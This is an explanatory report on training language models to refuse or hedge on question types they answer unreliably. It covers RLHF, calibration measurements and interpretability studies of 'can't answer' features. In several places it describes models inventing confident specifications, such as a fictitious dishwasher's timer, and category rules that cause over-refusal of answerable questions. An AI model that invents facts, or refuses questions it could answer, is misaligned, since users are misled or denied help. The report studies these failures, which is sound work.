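# Training language models to decline or hedge on kinds of question they answer poorly

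## What does it mean to train a default refusal or hedge?

Language models answer some kinds of question unreliably. For example, a developer may find in testing that a model often gets the features and prices of particular products wrong, and gives wrong answers as readily as right ones. One remedy is to train the model to decline all questions of that kind, answer them with a caution, or send the user to a better source. A common method for this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

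Suppose a user asks whether the Calder D410, a fictitious dishwasher, has a delay timer. The model has no reliable information about the machine, but it replies that the D410 has a 24-hour timer, which the user sets in one-hour steps with a button to the left of the display. Nothing in the reply shows that it is a guess, so a reader would assume it came from the specification sheet.

The model could have given a flat *refusal*, saying only that it has no reliable information about the D410. It could have given a *hedge*, saying that many dishwashers have a delay timer, often behind a button marked with a clock or a number of hours, but that it cannot confirm this one does. Or it could have offered a *redirection* to the manual, which the maker probably keeps online under the model number. A single reply can combine these, and a hedge that also points to the manual would probably serve this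 user better than a hedge alone.

Researchers call both refusals and hedges *abstention*. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query but treats it as a matter of degree. It uses a function r(x, y) of a question x and a candidate answer y, which equals 1 when the system abstains fully, 0 when it returns the answer unchanged, and a value in between when it abstains partially. The flat refusal has a value of 1, the invented timer 0, and the hedge somewhere in between. The survey also sorts the wording of abstentions into five types: the model says that it cannot assist, rejects the question, sets out several views without choosing, answers cautiously with a disclaimer because it detects a risk, or declines to commit because it lacks knowledge or certainty. The dishwasher replies belong to the last type.

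Wen and colleagues exclude replies that ignore or reframe the question, and count them as failures to follow instructions. This matters for hedges because a paragraph about delay timers in general, without an admission that the model cannot say whether it applies to the D410, answers a different question from the user's. The user may well believe afterward that the machine has a timer.

Any of these replies is a *default* if the model gives it unless something in the conversation calls for another. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a published account of how its models should behave, uses the term *guideline* for an instruction that context can implicitly override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Similarly, a user who pastes in the manual's page on the controls removes the reason to decline the dishwasher question.

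*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) distinguishes knowledge-seeking requests, where the model must rely on what it learned in training, from text-grounded requests, where the user supplies the source, and from creative requests. The default should apply only to knowledge-seeking requests. If the user pastes in the dishwasher's manual, a question about its timer becomes text-grounded. A request for an advertisement for an imaginary dishwasher is creative, and an invented timer does no harm there. The model has to tell these requests apart even though the words "dishwasher" and "timer" appear in all three.

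### From text prediction to a trained default

Developers first train a language model to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*. The model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token given the ones before it. Developers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The model can then continue whatever text a user supplies by producing one token after another.

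A language model's continuation of a prompt need not be an answer. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, gives the example of the unfinished prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a purely pretrained model, gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with a mention of the governor of Florida and scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

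The invented timer probably has the same origin. On the web, people usually answer questions about a product's features with a plain yes or no and some details, and seldom admit that they have never heard of the product. A model is therefore likely to produce a fluent specification whether or not the real one was in its training text.

*Supervised fine-tuning* comes next. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the model further on these prompts and answers, using the same next-token task. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described what became the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers, and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. If the examples include product questions followed by "I can't confirm that, but the manual will list it", the model learns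 to imitate that reply too. But the examples contain only answers worth copying, so they don't show the model that the invented timer is worse than the hedge.

Comparisons fill the gap. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so the four replies to the dishwasher question (the invention, the refusal, the hedge and the redirection) would yield six. The developer uses such pairs to train a *reward model*, which is a language model altered to output a single number in place of the next token. Write r(A) for the number it gives to answer A on some fixed prompt. The following formula connects these scores to people's choices:

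P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P is the probability that a person who compares the two answers picks A. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1 (e is the constant 2.718…). If the scores are equal, P is σ(0) = 0.5. If the hedge scores one point more than the invented timer, a person has a 73 percent chance of preferring the hedge, and a lead of two points raises that to 88 percent. The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person picks A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

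Only differences between scores matter here, because adding ten points to every answer's score changes no probability. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0.

The reinforcement learning itself is a loop. The developer draws prompts from a dataset, the model writes an answer to each, and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm (Ouyang and colleagues used one named proximal policy optimization, or PPO) then changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The loop repeats many times. In this setting the language model goes by the name of *policy*, with the symbol π, and training looks for the policy that maximises

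E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In the first term, x is a prompt from the dataset, y is an answer that the policy π writes to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. E means the average over many such prompts and answers, so the first term is the expected reward. In the second term, π₀ is the starting model, a frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It equals the log probability that π assigns to an answer minus the log probability that π₀ assigns to it, averaged over many prompts and answers written by the policy. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The developer chooses the number β, which sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

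The penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's judgement. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that the penalty lowers the reward for "putting mass where the reference would not", which means giving probability to answers that the starting model would be unlikely to produce.

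Suppose the starting model declines the D410 question 1 time in 100, and training raises the figure to 90 in 100 without changing the mix of the remaining replies. The divergence on that prompt is 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.99), or about 3.8. If the starting model had already declined 30 times in 100, the divergence at the same end point would be only about 0.8. Strengthening a reply therefore adds less divergence if supervised examples have already made it fairly common. Such a reply is also easier to find, since the loop can only reward answers that the model writes. Goldberg suggests starting with supervised examples because a model may never produce "I don't know" without them.

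Neither formula contains the developer's category. The category enters training through the prompts the developer includes and the way people rank the answers to them. The model has to learn what counts as a "product question" from these examples, without a definition.

Developers now use several variants of this recipe. Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI systems instead of people. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned score with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. RLHF in the strict sense is now one of several stages in what developers call post-training.

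### "Cannot" and "should not"

A model may use nearly the same words to decline the dishwasher question as to decline to explain how to build a bomb. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals from public training datasets by their reason. The "should not" group includes requests that are illegal, invade someone's privacy or seek dangerous information. The "cannot" group covers requests with an invalid premise or missing information, and requests that need a skill or format the model lacks, such as an image from a model that only writes text.

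They divide missing information into four types, and the dishwasher example can illustrate three. If the D410 went on sale after the developer collected the training text, the cause is the knowledge cutoff. If the specification existed by then but was not in that text, the cause is a limit of the training data. If a user asks only whether "my dishwasher" has a timer, the user has left out context, and the model should ask which machine it is. The fourth type, information that nobody has, does not apply because the manufacturer knows the answer.

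This scheme only roughly fits the case of a developer who knows that a model is weak in some category. A model's training data probably included the specifications of many dishwashers, some repeatedly and some in outdated versions, and the model probably retained them unevenly. Tests can give the developer an overall error rate for product questions without identifying which facts the model lacks.

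A model may refuse because it lacks reliable knowledge or because the answer could cause harm. One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask what would happen if the model's answer were correct. A correct answer about the dishwasher timer is exactly what the user needs, so referring the user to a good source solves the problem, and the model should stop refusing if the user pastes in the manual. In the bomb case, a correct answer is worse than a wrong one. Referring the user to a good source would supply the harmful information, and a pasted chemistry text should not end the refusal. The plain word *refusal* suits the case where the model lacks reliable knowledge, and *harm refusal* suits the other.

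More than one reason to decline can apply to the same question. Von Recum and colleagues gave up on mutually exclusive categories because one can almost always construct a request that falls under several. A question about a small child's medicine dose might call for caution both because the model's figures are unreliable and because an error could injure the child. Some "should not" refusals have nothing to do with harm. A retailer may instruct its shopping assistant not to discuss other brands, and the assistant will then decline the D410 question even if it knows the answer.

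OpenAI made a similar distinction in the first version of its Model Spec, in 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't provide information hazards" as a rule and "Express uncertainty" as a default behaviour, a category that gives more room to context. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

### A rule for the category or for each question

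A developer who wants fewer invented specifications can choose between two kinds of policy. Under a *category rule*, the model gives the default response to every question of one kind. Under a *question-level rule*, it answers when its estimated chance of being right is high enough and abstains otherwise. Most existing abstention methods use a question-level rule. Wen and colleagues describe these methods as estimating the model's confidence in a response and having it abstain when the estimate falls below a threshold.

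The two policies require different information. Under a category rule, the model has to judge by its topic whether a question x belongs to a category C, such as questions about the features of a named product. The developer has already decided how the model should respond to questions in C. Under a question-level rule, the model has to estimate its own probability p(x) of answering x correctly, and it answers when p(x) is at least a threshold t set by the developer.

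A category rule makes the model equally cautious about the obscure D410 and a best-selling machine with hundreds of online reviews. With accurate estimates, a question-level rule would let it answer for the best-seller and decline for the D410. The category rule therefore produces some *over-refusal*, meaning that the model declines questions it would have answered correctly. It also lowers *coverage*, the share of questions the model answers. A default hedge reduces both losses because the user still learns what is generally true of such machines.

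Goldberg calls training a model never to answer questions about people "only a very weak proxy" for abstaining when the answer is unknown. Abstaining only in those cases would be ideal, but it requires a model that can tell what it knows, and models often misjudge this. A rule covering a whole category of questions doesn't require that ability, because the developer tests the model to find out where it is unreliable. The developer can apply the rule through training or, as some prefer, through written instructions to the model. Either way, the case for treating well-known and obscure subjects alike weakens as the model gets better at estimating its own accuracy.

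## Can a model tell which questions it will get wrong?

A question-level rule works only if the model can usefully estimate p(x), its chance of answering question x correctly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early and detailed test of this ability in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They studied four language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and nearly all of their tests used models straight from pretraining.

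In their first method, the model answers a question, then sees the question again with its answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it assigns to the first option is *P(True)*. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50 percent and poorly calibrated. It was more useful when the prompt contained 20 worked examples, and also when the model first saw five of its own attempts at the question, though the attempts helped less with long answers. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50 percent were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

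The second method produces an estimate before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues call it *P(IK)*, for the probability that "I know". They added a small extra output to the model that gives this probability after the last token of the question. To train it, they had the model answer each question 30 times with some randomness. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, they trained the output to give about two-thirds for that question. In the dishwasher example, P(IK) would depend only on the question about the timer, whereas P(True) would also depend on the 24-hour timer the model had invented.

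Estimates can be good in two ways. They are *calibrated* if the model correctly answers 70 percent of the questions to which it gives an estimate of 70 percent, and likewise for every other value. They *discriminate* if questions the model gets right receive higher estimates than questions it gets wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets right has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen question it gets wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

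Calibration alone is not enough for a question-level rule. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of product questions correctly and estimates a 70 percent chance of being right on each one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates do not distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. Poor calibration is easier to fix than this. If every estimate is 20 points too high but the estimates rank the questions correctly, the developer can raise the threshold t by 20 points.

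The *Brier score* combines both properties. It is the average of (p − c)², where p is the estimate and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that always estimates 50 percent scores 0.25.

### How well the estimate carries over

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and then tried it on other tasks. They trained a second version on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming together. The results for the largest model were as follows.

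| Test questions | AUROC / Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC / Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The version trained only on trivia was very good at telling which arithmetic questions it would get right, but only a little better than chance at doing so for story completion. Its estimates for story completion were uniformly low, giving a Brier score of 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always estimating 50 percent. A threshold that suited trivia would have made the model decline many stories it could have completed correctly. Wider training helped on every task, including the word problems,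 which neither version saw in training, though the estimates for word problems went from mostly too low to too high.

P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information. The largest model's estimate was 18 percent for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78 percent when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although training had included no such articles. It should rise similarly when a user pastes in the dishwasher manual.

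It is less clear whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or how hard a question is for language models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size, A and B, trained on different text. Model A's average estimate was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on the 826 that only B answered correctly. Model B's averages were 0.409 and 0.477 on the same two sets. The estimates therefore contained some information about the individual model, but a gap of about six points is small, and general difficulty probably accounted for most of the rest. An estimate of general difficulty would still help a model separate questions about an obscure dishwasher from questions about a best-seller. It would help less with two equally well-known machines if one was missing from the training text.

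These were early models, and pretraining differs from the later stages of training. The one RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues examined looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions until they raised its *temperature*, which spreads probability more evenly over the possible tokens.

### Calibration by subject

In most later studies, researchers ask a finished model to state its confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, and their accuracy averaged 79 percent.

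The average combines sets with very different results. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6 percent right, and when judging whether someone else's answer was a fabrication. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the *hard–easy effect*.

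Michael and colleagues built another test, LifeEval, in which they could vary the difficulty without changing anything else. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and gives a probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from American life tables. For the one-year margin, the models gave an average probability of 34.2 percent, while the real probability was 9.6 percent.

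One explanation for the hard–easy effect is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so varies less than accuracy does. Suppose accuracy falls from 90 percent in one category to 40 percent in another, while stated confidence falls only from 85 to 65 percent. The model is then 5 points underconfident in the first category and 25 points overconfident in the second. If product questions follow this pattern, a model will be most overconfident in the categories where it is least accurate.

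*Reasoning models*, a newer kind that produces intermediate steps before an answer, did better on LifeEval, with an average *expected calibration error* of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. This error is the gap between average stated confidence and accuracy within groups of answers given with similar confidence, averaged across groups in proportion to their size. But anyone can tell from the wording of a LifeEval question that a one-year margin is harder to hit than a 20-year one, whereas the wording of a question about the D410 doesn't show whether its specification was in the training text.

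Knowledge tests across several fields also show that a model's overall score poorly predicts its score in any one category. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 questions on 42 topics, without giving them access to search. They told the models in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. A correct answer scored +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and only three models ended above zero. The best model varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

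Newer models have replaced these, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest. The score also mixes how much a model knows with how readily it abstains, so it doesn't measure self-knowledge alone. Still, a developer who wants to know how reliable a model is on one category has to test it on enough questions from that category. Jackson and colleagues published a tenth of their set, about 14 questions per topic, and warned that this is too small for conclusions about single fields.

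Pooling questions from all domains can also make an average misleading, because the easy domains dominate the result and hide poor calibration in the hard ones. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) measured Llama 3.1 70B in six factual domains. The model was almost always right about languages and rivers but much less often right about regions and awards. The study therefore calculates each score within a domain, then averages across domains.

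In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. The results also show that models can be underconfident on kinds of question they answer poorly. On questions the benchmark classes as unknowable, models tended to claim 25 percent confidence, its "I don't know" level, even though they were right far more often than that. Perhaps models recognise such questions as a type and give them all the same low figure. A rule for declining or hedging on a whole category does much the same, and in both cases correct answers are lost.

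Forecasting also provides some evidence on how accuracy varies by subject. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gave models questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Claude Opus 4.5 got 78.7 percent of the entertainment questions right and 36.4 percent of those on cryptocurrency. But there were only 11 cryptocurrency questions, and predicting an event is a different task from recalling a specification.

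### Does discrimination survive in weak categories?

If discrimination (the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones) stayed as good in weak categories, a question-level rule could still work there after the developer had adjusted the threshold. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) gives some evidence that it might. It tested four open-weight models and GPT-4.1 on three question sets of increasing specialisation, including 1,000 questions from medical entrance examinations. Accuracy fell as the models got smaller and the subjects more specialised, but discrimination stayed about the same.

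*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), by contrast, found little difference between the confidence that models stated in their correct and incorrect answers. Confidence depended more on where an answer came from. For one group of incorrect answers, it was near zero when the answer came from the user and up to 60 percent when the answer appeared as the model's own. Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. The two 2026 studies obtained confidence in different ways, so their results may both be right. If so, a developer would have to choose the method carefully, because asking a model how sure it is may reveal very little.

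Even if a model can tell which questions it will get wrong equally well in every category, most of its answers in a weak category can still be wrong. Suppose its estimates lead it to answer 80 percent of the questions it would get right and 30 percent of those it would get wrong. In a category where it would get 80 of 100 questions right, it answers 70, 64 of them correctly. In a category where it would get only 20 of 100 right, it answers 40, 16 of them correctly. A stricter threshold would remove some of the 24 wrong answers, along with some of the 16 correct ones.

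### Why some categories are worse than others

Rarity is the most familiar cause of wrong answers, because a fact that appears in few documents has little influence on a model's parameters. *On the biology of a large language model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) reports that invented answers are especially common on relatively obscure subjects. PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), contains many questions about little-known people and things, which the model must answer from memory. ElephantBench, from *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), also tests rarely mentioned facts, and separates complete recall from partial recall, where the model gives some of the verified answers and no wrong ones. Partial recall is probably common for products. For example, a model may remember three of a dishwasher's six programmes, and a single estimate of whether it "knows"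 the programmes would not show this.

Facts that change after training are a different problem. If the maker of the D410 cuts its price, the model's parameters still contain the old price. A confidence estimate based on how easily the model recalls an answer would probably still be high, because nothing in the model has changed. General knowledge tests reveal little about such errors. In AA-Omniscience, for instance, fewer than 2 percent of the questions concern information that first became available in 2025.

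Near-identical items are easy to confuse. A manufacturer may sell a D410, a D410S and a D412 that differ only in the timer and the cutlery tray, and text about one resembles text about the others. *RPTune* (2026), a system that helps a language model search shop catalogues, shows that a model can confuse variants even when it has the catalogue to consult. Across seven merchants, 8.1 percent of its errors were the right product in the wrong variant, and at one merchant the share was 27.2 percent. A model that answers from memory cannot compare the entries, so it would probably confuse variants more often, although the study did not test this.

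Questions about the model's own features are likely to combine all three causes. A developer usually collects the training text before finishing the model or writing its documentation, so the text contains little accurate information about the model. It often describes earlier models with similar names, and the developer may add or remove features after release. A user who asks a chatbot about its file-size limit may therefore get its predecessor's limit.

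It would help to have direct measurements for products, but a limited search of research preprints found no figures for how accurately models answer questions about named products from memory. Companies may have such figures and not publish them. The nearest published work measures other things:

- *ECKGBench* (2025) tests what models know about shopping in general, such as what a kind of product does or which season it suits.
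- *Contextually Aware E-Commerce Product Question Answering using RAG* (2025) tests answers that a system writes from retrieved documents, and records whether it replies "IDK" when the documents are insufficient.
- Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, study recommendations. They showed six models an alternative from an online community beside the car that the model itself had recommended, without naming the source of either. When the two differed, the models chose the alternative in only 1.9 to 6.5 percent of eligible cases. This suggests that models seldom abandon their own suggestions, but the community's choice may also be poor advice, so it does not show how often the models were wrong.

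### A default "can't answer" circuit

Confidence scores do not show what inside a model leads it to answer or decline. Anthropic's researchers studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model in the Claude family. They looked for *features*, patterns of activity in the network that each correspond to a recognisable concept, such as sports or a particular athlete. They then drew *attribution graphs*, which map how features raise or lower one another's activity as the model processes a prompt.

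One of the researchers' examples is Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. When the model was run as a plain text predictor and given a sentence to complete about the sport Batkin plays, it supplied pickleball. When they asked the question in the usual chat format, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. They attribute this change to fine-tuning.

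In the chat case, the graph contained a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the model responds that it lacks information or corrects the premise of a question. Features that respond to any chat prompt activate this group directly, so the model declines to answer by default. "Unknown name" features increase the group's activity further. They seem to become active whenever a name appears, unless something suppresses them.

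When a question concerns a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. Separate connections promote the names of sports, and the model answers "Basketball". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, therefore describes refusal as Claude's default behaviour, which recognition of a subject can switch off.

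The researchers tested this account by changing the features' activity directly:

- When they raised the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model stopped declining and named an apparently random sport, such as chess.
- When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
- When they raised the "unknown name" features during the Jordan question, the model did not decline, contrary to what the simple account predicts.

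The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. The researchers conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the explanation. The experiments are good evidence that the circuit influences refusals, but they don't show that it alone controls them, and they were done on one fairly small model.

The circuit can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in the right field that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

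In the Karpathy case, the researchers found several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When they substantially suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. They tentatively suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name, which weakened its default of declining even though it had no correct title to give. Recognising a name is a useful but imperfect clue to whether the model can answer a question about it.

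### The same signals in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found related mechanisms in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and left out those in between. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, to look for features active for only one of the two groups.

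Some features separated the groups well for all four types of entity, most clearly in the middle layers of the network. In published examples, the "unknown" feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men", while the "known" one responds to the correct names. The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. The "unknown" features were active more often for these songs and the "known" features less often, as expected if they track recognition.

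The researchers had found these features in a *base model*, which has only been pretrained, and then tested whether they also affected refusals in the fine-tuned chat version. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, so they could strengthen a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to that activity. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest Gemma model, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also declined to give the birthplace of the famous basketball player LeBron James. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply.

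Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. In one case, the model gave a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. As in Anthropic's experiments, the changes were large, about twice the size of the network's normal activity at that point.

These results suggest that fine-tuning for refusal can build on what the model learned in pretraining. The model already had a signal for whether it recognised an entity, and fine-tuning seems to have connected that signal to the reply. The signal also affects recall. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about an entity attended less to its name.

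The models used this information poorly when asked about it directly. When asked whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, the smaller Gemma model leaned towards "yes" even for ones it didn't know. Among questions that a chat version of Gemma attempted, one internal feature separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.732, so the model had some information about its likely errors but answered anyway. Training that sharpens self-knowledge tries to get models to use such information.

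### What this could mean for products

A familiar brand may make a model less likely to decline a question about an unfamiliar detail. This is inferred from the work on people, films and songs, as neither group tested products. Suppose the D410 were a best-seller. Hundreds of reviews would have made its name familiar, but few of them might mention the delay timer. The name could activate "known entity" features and suppress the "can't answer" features, as Karpathy's name apparently did, and the model would then invent a plausible answer about the timer. Users would therefore get invented answers about the products they ask about most, while the same model might decline to answer about a machine nobody had written about.

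The inference is stronger for some questions than for others. In one of Ferrando and colleagues' examples, the "unknown" feature responded to "Turquoise Submarine", an invented title, even though the sentence attributed it to the Beatles. Similarly, a made-up model number might still trigger caution when it follows a famous brand. The risk is probably greater when a question asks for a detail that few people have written about a real, well-known machine, because every name in the question is familiar.

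A developer could check what triggers a language model's existing caution by asking it about invented brands, invented products from well-known brands, and obscure details of well-known products. If the model declines the first two kinds of question but invents answers to the third, its caution depends on whether the name is familiar and does not stop it from making up details about familiar products.

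## Why does ordinary RLHF not teach the right amount of caution?

Language models often have some information about whether they will answer a question correctly, but answer anyway. Ordinary RLHF has produced models that invent facts and also hedge on simple questions, even though people can mark down invented answers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, that reinforcement learning can teach a model when to hold back, and Goldberg wrote up the argument in more detail.

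### Why imitation can teach guessing

Schulman described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, according to a summary of the talk by The Decoder, a technology news site. Fine-tuning teaches the model how to turn that graph into answers. Suppose one supervised example pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact, so the example only trains it to state facts it has already learned. Another example pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model did not learn this title in pretraining, the example trains it to guess, even though the answer is correct.

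A contractor could look up the Calder D410 dishwasher in its manual and write, correctly, that it has a delay timer. If the model is trained on this answer but has no information about the D410, then on Goldberg's account it may memorise this one fact, which does no harm but doesn't help with other machines. Or it may generalise, and learn to produce specifications for machines it knows nothing about. Developers want fine-tuning to generalise, but better generalisation makes this problem worse.

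Contractors who write example answers don't know which facts the model has. They may give an answer the model doesn't know, which teaches it to make up facts, or write "I don't know" for a question it could have answered, which teaches it to withhold information. Goldberg points out that a public model trained to copy GPT's answers will likewise learn to state facts it doesn't know, and may also learn to decline questions that it could have answered but GPT could not.

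Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers instead. A guess about a delay timer will sometimes be right and score well. But most guesses about details are wrong, so over many questions a model that guesses should score worse than one that relies on what it knows or abstains. In Schulman's account, supervised examples therefore show the model how to express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so.

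Goldberg also argues from learning theory that a teacher who only gives examples can mislead a learner by leaving some out. If every product question declined in the examples involves an obscure brand, the model may learn to be cautious only about obscure brands. A model that tries out its own answers would soon invent a detail about a famous brand, and a rater could mark the answer down.

Goldberg writes that the main argument "provably holds", but the post contains no formal proof. The argument assumes that a model trained to state facts it doesn't know will learn a general habit of guessing, and that whoever scores the answers can recognise the wrong ones.

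### Does the evidence from InstructGPT contradict this?

A reader objected under Goldberg's post that published results suggested the opposite. Ouyang and colleagues, including Schulman, had measured *hallucination*, a model's invention of information, in GPT-3 and in the InstructGPT models they trained from it. OpenAI's January 2022 post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives rates of 41.4 percent for GPT-3, 7.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, and 17.2 percent for InstructGPT, which also had RLHF. The paper's text gives 21 percent for InstructGPT. Supervised training greatly reduced invention, and by either figure the RLHF model invented more than the supervised one.

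Another reader replied that these results combine models of three sizes, and that the supervised model did better only at the largest size, by a small margin. Ouyang and colleagues say that they combined the sizes, but the rest of the reply is hard to reconcile with the combined figures, which differ by 9.4 points. If each size had equal weight and the supervised model was ahead only at the largest, its lead at that size would have to be at least 28 points. A smaller lead would be possible only if the sizes had different weights in the two groups. The paper shows the results by size in a chart, without a table of exact rates.

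A better answer to the objection is that these rates cover *closed-domain* tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should contain only information from the input. Goldberg's argument is about questions that a model must answer from memory. A model could learn from examples to stick to a supplied manual and still learn to guess when it has no manual.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions designed to catch models that repeat common falsehoods, which is closer to answering from memory. One version of the prompt contained six sample questions and answers. Another added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Such a reply is true but uninformative. The results for the largest models, calculated from the paper's figures, were as follows.

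| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | True and informative, with instruction | True but uninformative, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.1% | 24.4% | 20.6% | 64.6% |
| RLHF | 75.2% | 0.3% | 58.8% | 35.6% |
| RLHF with pretraining text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 68.9% | 2.3% | 31.5% | 29.5% |

RLHF made the models much more likely to give a true and informative answer, as Schulman's argument would predict, but it did not teach them to abstain by default. The RLHF models almost never gave a true but uninformative answer without the instruction, and did so about a third of the time with it.

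This evidence is limited, partly because specially trained language models judged these answers instead of people. In their human evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues describe the gains as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3. TruthfulQA also tests whether a model avoids popular myths, and a model may well know the right answer to such a question. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what a model does when it has no information about a dishwasher.

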